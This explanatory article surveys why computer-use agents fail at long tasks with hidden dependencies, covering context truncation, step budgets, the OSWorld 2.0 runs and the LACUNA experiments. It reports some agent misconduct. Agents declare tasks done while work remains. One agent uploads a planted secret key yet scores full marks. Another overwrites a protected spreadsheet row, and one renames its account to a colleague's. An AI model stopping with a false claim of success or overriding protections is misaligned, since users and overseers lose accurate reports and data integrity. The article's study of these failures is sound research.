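# Hidden long-term dependencies in agent workflows: why AI agents rarely return to earlier steps and run out of budget

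## Hidden dependencies, backtracking and step budgets

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It observes the state of some software, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it judges the task finished or reaches a limit. Agents now operate ordinary desktop programs this way, reading the screen and moving the mouse, and their tasks have grown long. The median task in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, takes a person about 1.6 hours. Such tasks can depend on a fact that appears early in one application and matters only much later in another. Two common explanations for agents' failures at these tasks are that agents, unlike people, don't go back for information they lack, and that they simply run out of steps. Testing either explanation requires a careful definition of what counts as going back and what counts as a step.

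Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual page for letting Claude models control a desktop, describes the loop in which the model works. A developer sends the model a request, such as saving a picture of a cat. The model replies with one or more tool calls, such as clicking, typing or taking a screenshot. The developer's program carries them out in order and returns the results, and the model replies again. A reply without a tool call ends the run. Each turn of this loop is a step, and one step may hold several calls, because the model can batch a short sequence of actions and look at the screen afterwards. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with its observations, actions and any written reasoning in order.

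Software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates the agent, which chooses the actions, from the harness, which executes tools, manages memory and handles retries. The harness also determines what the model can see.

### A supplier code at step 12

Suppose a manager asks an agent to order replacement filters from the vendor the maintenance team picked. At step 12 the agent opens an email that names the vendor and, under the signature, gives a supplier code. The agent then compares quotes in a spreadsheet, checks stock in another program and gets approval over the company chat. At step 140 it reaches a purchasing form that requires the supplier code.

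The form's need for the code is a hidden long-term dependency because a later step depends on something from much earlier, and nothing in the manager's request or the email indicated this. If the manager had written "use the supplier code in Tuesday's email", the dependency would have been explicit. The two steps would be just as far apart, but the agent would know at step 12 what to write down and at step 140 where to look.

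The gap of 128 steps is specific to this run, and another agent might reach the form at step 60. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore measure a task by the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. In their example, buying wireless headphones under $200 takes eight effective actions, however many clicks an agent makes.

When the agent chooses its action at step 140, it can use only what is in its context window, which is the text and images that the harness sends for that one choice. Screenshots fill the window quickly. Anthropic estimates that each one takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the small units used to measure a model's input, so 140 screenshots take between 140,000 and about 250,000 tokens. A harness that kept them all would resend them at every step.

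Most harnesses remove parts of the history instead. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) describes an agent that works from screenshots alone and whose harness keeps at most 20 of them. When a twenty-first arrives, the harness replaces the ten oldest with a fixed placeholder text but leaves the reasoning and actions that went with them. Removing ten at a time keeps the start of the prompt stable, which lets the servers reuse earlier computation. Under that rule, the screenshot of the email would disappear at step 31. The code would remain only if the agent had happened to copy it into its written reasoning, and nothing at step 12 suggested that it should.

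Text also accumulates in the agent's history. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the history once it passes a set size and the harness continues from the summary. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) warns that this can lose information the task needs, and describes a system in which the model itself decides what to summarise and can fetch the originals from an archive. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) likewise moves bulky tool outputs to outside storage and leaves stubs in their place. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to improve the summaries so that they keep an extracted spreadsheet value and its source file but discard the navigation that led there.

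Even a good summary depends on a guess about which facts will matter, and that guess is hard when a dependency is hidden. Keeping an archive doesn't require this guess, but the agent must later realise that there is something to fetch.

### Four ways to fail

Say the form goes in with a wrong code. Several quite different histories could lie behind it.

The agent may never have read the code, because it opened the email but did not scroll down to the signature. Better memory would not help in that case.

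The agent may also have read the code, only for the harness to drop it from the context. Wang, Bai and colleagues call this "memory limitation". In their example, an agent scrolls through a long list of a project's contributors and loses the earlier figures when the history no longer fits in the context window.

The agent may also fail to use the code even though it is still in the context window at step 140. The same paper calls this "catastrophic forgetting", a confusing label, since nothing has left the window. In its example, a shopping agent sets a filter for new goods only and then, after a long stretch of navigation, puts a refurbished item in the cart, even though the restriction is still in the window.

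Finally, the agent may notice that it lacks the code and carry on without going back to the email, which is still a few clicks away in the inbox. It may type something plausible, leave the field blank, or stop and report the order as placed.

These failures need different fixes: more careful reading, a better harness, a model that attends better to what is in its context, or a habit of returning to earlier steps. They are easy to confuse. A stored trajectory usually holds every screenshot, but the model at step 140 saw only those the harness had kept, so an analyst reading the stored run can conclude that the model ignored a fact when the harness had dropped it.

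Wang, Bai and colleagues give a rough breakdown of why agents fail. They used a language model to label more than 3,100 failed trajectories from web, operating-system, database and simulated-robot tasks, with agents running on models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generation. Lost information, ignored information and false assumptions made up 27.5% of the failures. The rest came from planning errors, misread instructions, changes in the environment and mistakes carried forward. The researchers checked the labelling model against a human on only 40 trajectories.

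*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. It did in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Most of the runs were short, with medians of 33 and 9 steps in the two main groups, so an overflowing context window probably explains little of this. But in a team, the evidence may never reach the agent that needs it, and evidence against a mistake is not quite the same as a missing piece of information, such as a supplier code. A language model did the annotation in this study too.

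### Backtracking and looping

An agent that arrives at the form without the code can still finish the task by switching to the mail program, finding the email, reading the code and returning to the form. This takes perhaps half a dozen steps. It is an example of backtracking, which means going back to an earlier source, record or decision to reread or change it.

Looping can look much like backtracking from the outside. An agent that is looping repeats an action, or a short series of actions, without gaining information or making progress. For example, it presses the submit button, gets an error on the form, and presses the button again. Counting repeated actions is not enough to distinguish looping from backtracking, because an agent that opens the inbox three times may be collecting three facts or repeatedly failing to find one.

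Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a nearly pure example of looping in a simulated software company. The agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although two of its observations had shown what was wrong.

Rereading the chat could have revealed the wrong recipient in a few steps, but the agent would still have had to change the account's name back. Going back to read something takes few steps, while changing an earlier decision can mean undoing its effects in other systems, and some effects, such as a sent message, cannot be undone.

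### What a budget counts

A step budget is the maximum number of steps a run may take before the harness stops it. Without one, the agent waiting for Alex Turner could have kept running up costs indefinitely. Anthropic includes an iteration limit in its sample code to prevent endless loops and unexpected costs. *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, gives similar reasons: a model can get stuck with no realistic prospect of finishing, and a command can hang. Giving every agent in a benchmark the same budget also makes their scores comparable, since an agent with 500 steps has more chances to recover than one with 100.

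Limits come in several currencies. Take a single step in which the model clicks on a field, types a word and takes a screenshot:

| Limit on | What this step uses up |
|---|---|
| Steps (turns) | One |
| Tool calls | Three |
| Messages | Four: the model's reply and three results |
| Tokens | Everything the harness sent, old screenshots included, plus the reply |
| Clock time | The whole duration, including waits for a busy server |
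| Working time | The duration without such waits |

Batching therefore lets an agent do more within a step budget, but not within a budget of tool calls. A limit on total tokens is reached sooner when the agent retains more screenshots, because each one counts again at every step. Inspect also lets an evaluator count only the tokens that the model produces. None of these measures tracks the agent's effects on outside systems. The Alex Turner run comprised 98 agent actions over 22 minutes, but the damage came from just two changes to outside systems, the only ones that Wang, Wen and colleagues counted in the run.

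UK AISI notes that Inspect still scores a run that hits its limit, nearly always as incorrect. The score alone does not show whether running out of steps caused the failure or resulted from an earlier one. For example, an agent might reach the purchasing form at step 140 and still have to fetch the code. With a budget of 142 steps, it does not have time, and a larger budget might let it succeed. With a budget of 150, it has time, but if it spends the last ten steps pressing the submit button, it would probably spend another hundred the same way.

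### Errors that compound

The usual account of why long tasks fail more often is a piece of arithmetic. If a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole, then

success = p^n.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 140-step task with probability 0.99^140, or about 24%. Its chance of success drops below one half at step 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves for the task length at which success falls to a level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the halfway point from 69 steps to 693, so a small gain in per-step accuracy can multiply the length of task an agent can manage.

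Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to the time a task takes a person. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data behind both views cannot show which is right, because the data compare different tasks. If an agent is weak at some tasks and strong at others, failures on the weak ones come early, and the average risk appears to decline even if the risk within each task is constant.

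The formula assumes that errors are independent, but experiments have found departures from independence in both directions. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, so it may matter less for current agents.

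Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *APIFlow-Bench*, which gave 19 models chains of subtasks in simulated web services. The models passed 20-subtask chains 33 percentage points more often than predicted by multiplying their success rates on the separate subtasks. The benchmark's design probably explains part of this surplus, since later subtasks seldom depended on earlier ones and efficient runs made fewer than 20 calls. Chen and colleagues treat independent compounding as a baseline for comparison, not an established law, which seems right.

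In the supplier example, the formula wrongly counts step 140 as one more step with a 1% risk. The outcome there depends almost entirely on what happened at step 12 and on what the harness has kept since.

The formula also leaves out repair. Wang, Wen and colleagues sketch a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost for good. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps, compared with about six in ten if agents have a 25% chance per step of noticing and repairing an error. The percentages are illustrative, so the size of the gain means little, but the model shows how going back for a missing code could matter as much as not losing it.

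## OSWorld 2.0: an expense claim spread over several applications

The supplier code was an invented example. *OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators released in June 2026, contains 108 tasks with similar dependencies. The researchers published step-by-step accounts of several runs along with the scores, so readers can see what an agent did with a fact it had met a few hundred steps earlier.

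### The benchmark

Each task is a single piece of office, creative or technical work, such as completing a visa application or rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. The researchers kept a task only if its difficulty came from steps that depend on one another. Agents work on a real desktop with ordinary programs and 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, including a mail service, a bank and a team chat. Every run therefore starts with the same inbox and bank records. New messages can arrive on the websites while the agent is working, and in some tasks the agent can ask questions of a simulated user, a language model given a fixed set of facts about the task.

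The median human time of 1.6 hours is roughly 48 times that of the original OSWorld. These times are approximate because they come from ranges that two annotators gave for each task, such as two to five hours. Annotators also completed every task to confirm it was solvable, but the failure analysis covers only agents.

OSWorld 2.0 scores only the final state of the files and websites, with an average of 27 checks per task. The partial score is the weighted share of checks passed, and the binary score is the share of tasks in which every check passes. The steps an agent takes don't affect its score, so it gets no credit for reading the right email if it never enters the figure in the form.

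Seven models worked from screenshots. The standard budget was 500 steps, with further runs at 150 and 300. Some agents could batch their tool calls.

### The expense claim

In Task 008, a researcher wants to be reimbursed for the costs of attending the NeurIPS 2025 conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The instruction says that the receipts are in the inbox, the charges are in the bank account, some extra material is on the desktop, and the reimbursement policy is already open. It also says that the agent can find the researcher's personal details in an earlier expense report. The OSWorld 2.0 paper describes a run that took 493 steps in five applications.

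The agent starts with the policy, and at step 9 it reaches the account codes for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare, and the rules for attachments. It then goes to the inbox, which holds receipts for the conference, two flight itineraries and two Airbnb stays. At step 97 it opens the receipt for three nights in San Diego, and at step 102 the one for four nights in Menlo Park. The second receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent could easily pick the wrong number.

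At step 139 the agent opens the old expense report and finds the employee number and cost centre. At step 249 it filters the bank's transactions by travel and compares the four charges with receipts that it read about 150 steps earlier. At step 274 it runs a script that assembles three attachments from screenshots of the evidence. It doesn't fill in the first page of the new claim, which requires the employee number, until step 290. It submits the claim at step 492 and scores 0.76.

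The researchers describe two further complications in the task, although neither appears in their account of this run. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain, so the agent has to revisit earlier decisions. The evidence also contains inconsistencies that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask about them before it submits the claim.

| What the agent needs | Where it is | When it matters | What points to it |
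|---|---|---|---|
| Account codes | Policy, step 9 | Expense lines, after step 290 | The instruction to follow the policy |
| Amounts and dates | Receipts, steps 97 and 102 | Bank check at step 249, then the expense lines | The instruction, which names the inbox |
| Employee number, cost centre | Earlier report, step 139 | First page of the claim, step 290 | The instruction, which names the report |
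| Changed circumstances | Email that arrives mid-task | Decisions already made | Nothing |
| Inconsistent evidence | Spread over several documents | Question to the user before submission | Nothing |

Most of these dependencies are long but not hidden. Only those in the last two rows are hidden in the strict sense. OSWorld 2.0 uses the employee number as its example of "implicit-state inference", its label for tasks that need information the instruction does not state. But the instruction says where to look for the number, and the agent fetched it and used it 151 steps later.

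The run lost points on two smaller matters: the location for the per diem (a fixed daily travel allowance) and some images missing from the attachments. Both trace back to material the agent had handled much earlier. Nothing on an Airbnb receipt indicates that the town will matter as well as the total, so the per-diem location may be this run's closest parallel to the supplier code.

The researchers give two explanations for the errors in this task. One is that agents store early findings only in their compressed reasoning and forget exact details by the time they reach the final form. The other is that the agent submitted the claim without checking it against the evidence. As with the supplier code, telling the two apart requires a record of what the harness had kept in the context window, in addition to the score. The budget may also have played a part. The agent had eight of its 500 steps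 left when it submitted, hardly enough to reopen the receipts and correct an expense line.

### A key in the repository and a shortfall in the bank

A safety test in the same benchmark is a cleaner example of a hidden dependency. Task 026 asks the agent to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab, a site for sharing code. The researchers had planted fake credentials in the project. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 printed a file of credentials at step 36 and called them "not relevant". At step 56 it read a program containing a secret key and treated the key as information about how the program runs. By step 391 it had uploaded that program with the key still in it and was checking the file list to confirm that the job was done.

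Nothing in the instruction or the program showed that the key would matter 335 steps later. Backtracking would have taken little work, because the agent only had to remove the key before uploading. Yet the run received a full score of 1.0, and only a separate safety check found the leak. Task scores can therefore miss this type of failure entirely.

Agents sometimes connect a late requirement with an early document. In Task 024, a student wants to apply for a US visa document, but the bank certificate on file shows $12,000 and the programme costs $18,000. The agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 completed all nine questionnaires, compared the portal's funding rule with the certificate, and stopped before signing to ask the user for a new certificate. When the new certificate arrived with the same account number and deposit date as the old one, the agent questioned that too. Weaker agents submitted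 the application despite the shortfall. The portal helped by displaying an explicit warning that it would reject applications with insufficient funds, whereas the agent had no such warning about the key.

### A purchase order whose rules change

In Task 035, an accountant wants the agent to fill in a purchase-order form from several teams' requests. A manager has posted the rules in the team chat, including spending limits and approved vendors. While the agent reads the requests, new messages arrive. One makes an exception for a camera that the marketing team wants. A later one raises the hardware spending limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved hardware vendor.

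The later message affects work the agent has already done. Suppose the agent refused a $1,500 computer under the first limit. The computer may now belong on the form, but the agent can't discover this by checking the form, because refused requests have no row there. It has to return to the requests and decide each one again.

None of the three runs the researchers describe got this right. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, changed the protected row, and used only some of the later corrections.

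The researchers conclude that once an early decision has become part of an agent's plan, the agent often doesn't fully repair the plan when later evidence calls for it. The MiniMax run fits this conclusion, but the Opus run looks more like a failure to notice a message, and GPT-5.5's mistake had little to do with the messages. The difference matters for the fix, because a habit of revisiting decisions won't help an agent that hasn't seen the reason to revisit them.

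### Scores by length and type of task

The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.8 with batching, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. Some gap is inevitable when a task has 27 checks and failing one check fails the task. But if agents passed or failed each check independently, they would have to pass about 94% of the checks to complete 20.6% of tasks. The actual average is far lower, so the passes must be concentrated in certain tasks.

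Completion also falls as tasks get longer:

| Time for a person | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 also completed none of the longest tasks. There were only 17 of these, and an agent with a true success rate of 5% would complete none of them about 40% of the time, so a zero is weaker evidence than it looks. But the drop after 137 minutes appears in both columns and seems real.

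The decline does not fit the compounding formula. If an agent completes 20% of half-hour tasks and its errors compound at a constant rate, it should complete about 4% of one-hour tasks. These agents completed 19% of the tasks in the second group. Task length is also not the only difficulty. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were still hard for the agents, with average partial scores below 0.3. In one of them, a pop-up moves around the screen, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

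The researchers also conclude that agents are weakest where they must recover or maintain hidden state, namely in tasks with unstated information, many items to track, conflicting sources, or changes partway through. The raw scores do not show this clearly. Each cell below gives the partial score followed by the binary score.

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
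| All tasks | 108 | 49.1 / 13.9 | 49.5 / 13.0 |
| Unstated information | 43 | 50.4 / 18.6 | 47.3 / 14.0 |
| Many items to track | 43 | 52.5 / 11.6 | 50.6 / 14.0 |
| Conflicting sources | 39 | 48.0 / 15.4 | 51.4 / 20.5 |
| Changes partway through | 10 | 45.1 / 30.0 | 46.2 / 30.0 |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2 / 9.1 | 37.5 / 9.1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 completed a higher share of the tasks with unstated information than of all tasks, and both models did worse at following tutorials. Tasks that change partway through were the only one of the four hidden-state types where all five models in this comparison had below-average partial scores, and there are only ten such tasks.

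The researchers reasonably answer that raw scores mix up causes. One task can belong to several types, and an agent may fail for another reason before it reaches the hidden fact. For three models, they therefore judged whether each run had reached the difficulty in question and whether it had failed because of it. Their conclusion is easiest to defend as an interpretation of those judgements. It also concerns a broader category than hidden dependencies, as the employee number shows.

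### Recovery and repair

To see how agents used their steps, the researchers divided runs into windows of five steps and classified the activity in each. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of activity for every model. For Claude Opus 4.7, recovery was under 2% and repair about 3%. Across the models, reading the screen made up 15.5%, extracting information 12.8% and verification 9.8%.

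The researchers expect more self-repair to bring outsized gains. They may be right, but the study lacks the comparison needed to interpret the figure. A careful person might also spend little time on repair because they made few mistakes. The self-repair category is also narrower than backtracking. For example, the study probably classifies reopening an email to reread a total as extracting information. CUA-Recovery, a benchmark in which agents resume their own failed runs, tests repair more directly.

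A second set of labels, which GPT-5.5 assigned and people then checked, suggests that looping was widespread. One label covers retries, resets and redundant checks that bring too little new information for the agent to make progress. It applied to 91% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.7, 95% of those by MiniMax M3 and 56% of those by GPT-5.5. The two sets of figures are compatible if most runs contained some looping but it made up only a small part of each run. The labels are evidence that agents often retry rather than simply press ahead, and that much of the retrying produces no progress.

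### Whether the agents ran out of steps

Snorkel AI, a data company that worked on the benchmark, has an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard on its website with results for all three budgets. These results appear below, again as partial and binary scores, with the original study's figures for the average number of steps at the largest budget and the share of runs labelled as substantially limited by steps or time.

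| Agent | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps | Average steps | Limited by steps or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7 / 13.0 | 49.5 / 13.0 | 49.5 / 13.0 | 95 | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0 / 4.6 | 35.8 / 6.5 | 41.5 / 8.3 | 253 | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.3 / 4.6 | 39.8 / 13.0 | 49.1 / 13.9 | 318 | 24.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.2 / 1.9 | 16.6 / 3.7 | 22.3 / 4.6 | 327 | 31.5% |

The step budget made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's completion rate. Running the whole benchmark cost about $2,750 at both 300 and 500 steps, so the agent can hardly have used the extra 200. The limit of 150 steps cut off some work, since the cost fell by about a third, but the completion rate stayed at 13%.

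Claude Opus 4.7 took one action per step in these runs, and its results depended much more on the budget. It completed five tasks with 150 steps, fourteen with 300 and fifteen with 500. The last 200 steps raised its partial score by nine points but let it finish only one more task.

Of its 108 runs, 26 were labelled as substantially limited by steps or time, even though it averaged only 318 steps. That count is probably an upper bound on the failures that a bigger budget would have fixed. By the researchers' definition, such runs usually ran short after long exploration, retries or slow progress, so running out was often the result of an earlier problem.

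Stopping too soon was far more common. Depending on the model, 75% to 83% of runs were labelled as stopping or declaring success while important work remained or the result had not been checked enough. GPT-5.5 had the highest share, and on average it stopped with about 400 steps unused. A run can carry both labels, and at least four Opus runs did. Those agents may have hurried to finish as the limit approached, but the labels alone cannot show that.

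Batching complicates the comparison further. When Claude Opus 4.7 could batch its actions, it averaged 161 steps instead of 318, while its tool calls rose from 318 to 597. It completed 18.2% of the tasks instead of 13.9%, with the same partial score. The difference of four or five tasks could be chance, but it is also consistent with the step limit having slightly lowered the completion rate without batching.

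Later agents may again behave differently. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) includes the company's own agent, Navigator n2, which also batches its actions. Its partial score rose from 45.5% at 150 steps to 62.0% at 300, but only to 65.2% at 500. At 150 steps it was level with GPT-5.5, but it gained much more from the next 150. Extra steps help an agent that keeps doing useful work more than they help one that has already declared the task finished.

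### Scores since June

Agents now score much higher than in the original results. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Snorkel leaderboard with a binary score of 44.3% and a partial score of 77.7%. Its binary score was more than double the best completion rate in June, but it still failed more than half of the tasks.

These scores are not very stable. The same leaderboard has a second entry for Claude Opus 5, with the same effort and tool settings, at 31.4% binary and 68.3% partial. One likely reason, according to Steel, a site that collects published results, is that an August release of the benchmark changed both tasks and grading, and developers have reported results on different versions. Steel lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% binary and 77.9% partial, in a run for which Anthropic modified tasks and grading. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Google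 reported 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, both on a subset of tasks that work offline. Results from custom harnesses, such as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which adds command-line tools, are even harder to compare. Neither the Snorkel leaderboard nor Steel has a score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models of November 2026.

How capable the agents look also depends on which score is reported. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the binary score, which shows the best agents failing most tasks. Steel ranks agents by the partial score, which shows them passing more than three quarters of the checks. For a reimbursement claim, the binary score is probably closer to what the user cares about, although a claim with one wrong location is more useful than no claim.

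The improvement suggests that the models were a bigger obstacle than the step limit. The standard limit is still 500 steps, and newer agents complete many tasks within it that defeated the agents of June. The comparison isn't clean, because the benchmark has changed and batching has become more common. The failure analysis covers models from the first half of 2026. Newer agents may still lose details, miss messages and stop early, but the proportions of these failures have probably changed.

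### A simulated working day

Claude Fable 5.2 does appear in a newer test, *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), which put 18 models through 56 simulated working days, each in a different company. Each day lasts nine simulated hours and involves nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent handles routine requests while working on a project that spans several departments and includes parts only the colleagues can complete. New events keep arriving. The agent passes a day only if it meets every required responsibility and takes no prohibited action.

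This creates different long-term dependencies. The handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), and the agent has to follow its procedures through a chain of dependent steps. A rule it reads in the morning could determine whether an action is allowed in the afternoon, even if the afternoon's request contains no mention of it. The agent must also keep track of what it has asked colleagues to do and return to the project when they have done it.

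Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. Since all the models faced the same days, the wide spread suggests that some are better than others at keeping track of a long piece of work. The pass rates don't show whether the weaker models forgot rules, overlooked new requests or never returned to a colleague's answer.

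## LACUNA and VESTIGE: removing and restoring a needed fact

Scores on desktop tasks don't show whether an agent that got a late step wrong had lost a fact or found the step hard. Comparing tasks doesn't resolve this, because tasks that require more memory also tend to be harder in other ways. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with LACUNA, a framework of artificial tasks in which they could take a needed fact away from an agent, put it back, and see whether the error disappeared. Their second tool, VESTIGE, looks for signs of the same problem in logs of real programming work, where they had no control over what the agent could see.

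### How much an agent has to keep

When an agent is partway through a task, some of what it has seen no longer matters, but some could still change what it should do. Mehrotra and colleagues define the Execution Information Requirement (EIR) as the smallest amount of information about the past that must stay accessible for the agent to be sure of finishing correctly.

The example is a bug in how a program handles time zones. The agent has explored the code and now has to decide only which file to edit and whether the function should return a time with a zone attached ("aware") or without one ("naive"). There are six possible histories of exploration. In two of them, the agent took different routes but should now edit dates.py and return an aware time, so it can safely forget which route it took. A third history requires editing the same file but returning a naive time, so the agent must be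 able to tell it apart from the first two. The six histories form four groups, one for each distinct pair of decisions. Telling four groups apart takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or two yes-or-no facts.

The general definition works the same way. Two histories, x and x′, belong together if the correct outputs are identical for every sequence of future inputs u that the task allows:

F(x, u) = F(x′, u) for all u.

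If the histories form N groups, then

EIR = log₂ N bits.

An agent with fewer than N distinguishable memory states would end up in the same state after at least two histories that call for different responses, and it would get one of them wrong however capable it was. A note of which group applies is always enough. Memory here includes everything the agent can reach, including files and outside storage. In the purchasing example, the supplier code still counts as accessible while the email is in the inbox.

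EIR can also measure how much information a hidden dependency forces an agent to keep. In one LACUNA task, the agent produces a series of four-digit answers, and each step may use any two of the previous 16. The agent learns which two only at that step, so it has to keep all 16, which takes about 213 bits. If the task required only a final total, about 13 bits would be enough.

The measure describes what would guarantee success in every allowed case, but an agent with less may still succeed by luck or because its case is easy. Calculating the measure requires a full list of what might be needed later, which nobody has for an ordinary office task.

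Mehrotra and colleagues then define information pressure as the requirement divided by the available storage capacity, with both in bits:

P = EIR / C.

An agent that needs 16 values and has room for eight is under a pressure of 2. No agent can guarantee a correct result when the pressure is above 1. At 1 or below, an agent can guarantee one only if it keeps the right values and uses them correctly.

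### Generated tasks

Most LACUNA tasks in the study have 64 steps. In Stepwise Sum, each step supplies a new number and names two earlier answers. The agent adds the three and gives the last four digits of the sum. In Stepwise Maximum, the agent gives the largest value instead of the sum. In Store–Recall, the agent receives a number to store on odd steps and must give a recently stored number on even steps.

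In the basic set-up, the harness clears the context at every step and shows the agent only its most recent answers, as many as the researchers choose. The agent has no other copy of the older answers. The prompts are short, so the context window never overflows.

The study used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Before removing anything, the researchers checked that each model could do the work with every earlier answer in view. The three stronger models made essentially no errors on the three tasks. GPT-4.1 Mini made no errors on Store–Recall but got only 4% of the sums right, so the researchers left it out of the sum and maximum tests. Without this check, they could have mistaken weak arithmetic for lost information.

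The three stronger models became less accurate as the harness showed them fewer earlier answers. In these runs, each step could refer back up to 16 steps, and the agents could not retrieve answers that were no longer shown.

| Answers kept | Store–Recall | Stepwise Maximum | Stepwise Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 87.5% | 83.6% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 77.3% | 77.0% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 57.0% | 8.9% |

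The Store–Recall scores overstate how well the agent recalls stored numbers. Half of the steps only supply a number to store, and the agent gets those right regardless, so a score of 66.7% means it answered about a third of the recall questions correctly.

### Putting the fact back

The central experiment used Store–Recall with a reach of eight steps and four answers kept. Whenever a recall step required a number that had dropped out of the prompt, the researchers ran the step in three versions: with nothing added to the prompt, with the missing number added, and with a different number of the same length from the same task added. They later ran similar comparisons on the other two tasks.

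| Test | Nothing added | Irrelevant number | Missing number restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store–Recall, affected steps only | 11.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Stepwise Maximum, whole run | 64.2% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Stepwise Sum, whole run | 41.0% | 44.4% | 93.4% |

The first row shows the clearest result. All four models scored 100% with the missing number and 0% with the irrelevant one. The two added numbers were equally long, so prompt length can't explain the difference. But in Store–Recall the missing number is itself the answer, so the 100% is unsurprising. The 0% is lower than the 11.3% with nothing added, which suggests that the agents mistook the irrelevant number for the right one.

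The researchers attribute the 11.3% to lucky guesses. A blind guess at a four-digit number would almost never succeed, but the answers still visible included replies to earlier recall questions, some of which would have repeated the missing number. If the questions are spread evenly, an agent that picks one of the four visible numbers would be right roughly one time in ten.

The other two rows are more convincing evidence about harder tasks, because the agent still had to compare or add after it got the number back. Restoring the missing results in Stepwise Sum raised accuracy to 93.4%, the same as in a set-up that had never lost them.

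### Enough room, wrong contents

In the Store–Recall test, the information pressure was only 1. Four stored numbers were eligible for the next question, and the harness kept four answers. But it kept the latest four, and two of those were replies to earlier questions. No later step would ask about those replies. A harness that discarded them first would have had room for every number the agent needed.

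The Stepwise Sum test in the table had the same problem. The agent had room for 16 answers and never needed more than 16, but the harness discarded whichever answer had gone unused for longest. Because the task picks its references at random, recent use is a poor predictor of whether the next step will need an answer. Under this rule, the agent scored 41.0% with room for 16 answers and came close to 100% only with room for 32.

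Deployed systems can make similar mistakes. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the result would be used only to check whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were barely better than random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such checks, did much better at the same size. A control experiment showed that the errors came from information lost in the compaction.

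The test is artificial, since few users need to check membership in a list of 15,000 items. But the service had exact information about the form of the later questions, which is more than an agent usually has when it reads an email. Tirmazi and colleagues also prove a result similar to EIR, except that theirs allows some errors. They show that the shortest summary that can be used to answer a set of questions at a given error rate is as long as the shortest message one party would have to send another so that the recipient could answer them at that rate.

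### How one gap spreads

Performance drops far more on Stepwise Sum than on Store–Recall because a wrong sum becomes an input to later sums, which then come out wrong even when the agent adds correctly. A wrong answer to a recall question usually doesn't affect other answers.

Mehrotra and colleagues traced this in one 64-step run with 12 answers kept. The first 13 answers were right. At step 14 the agent needed a number that was no longer visible, and it made its first error. Only six of the last 51 answers were correct. None of the 45 errors were arithmetic errors; 19 came at steps where an input was missing, and 26 at steps where every input was visible but at least one was already wrong.

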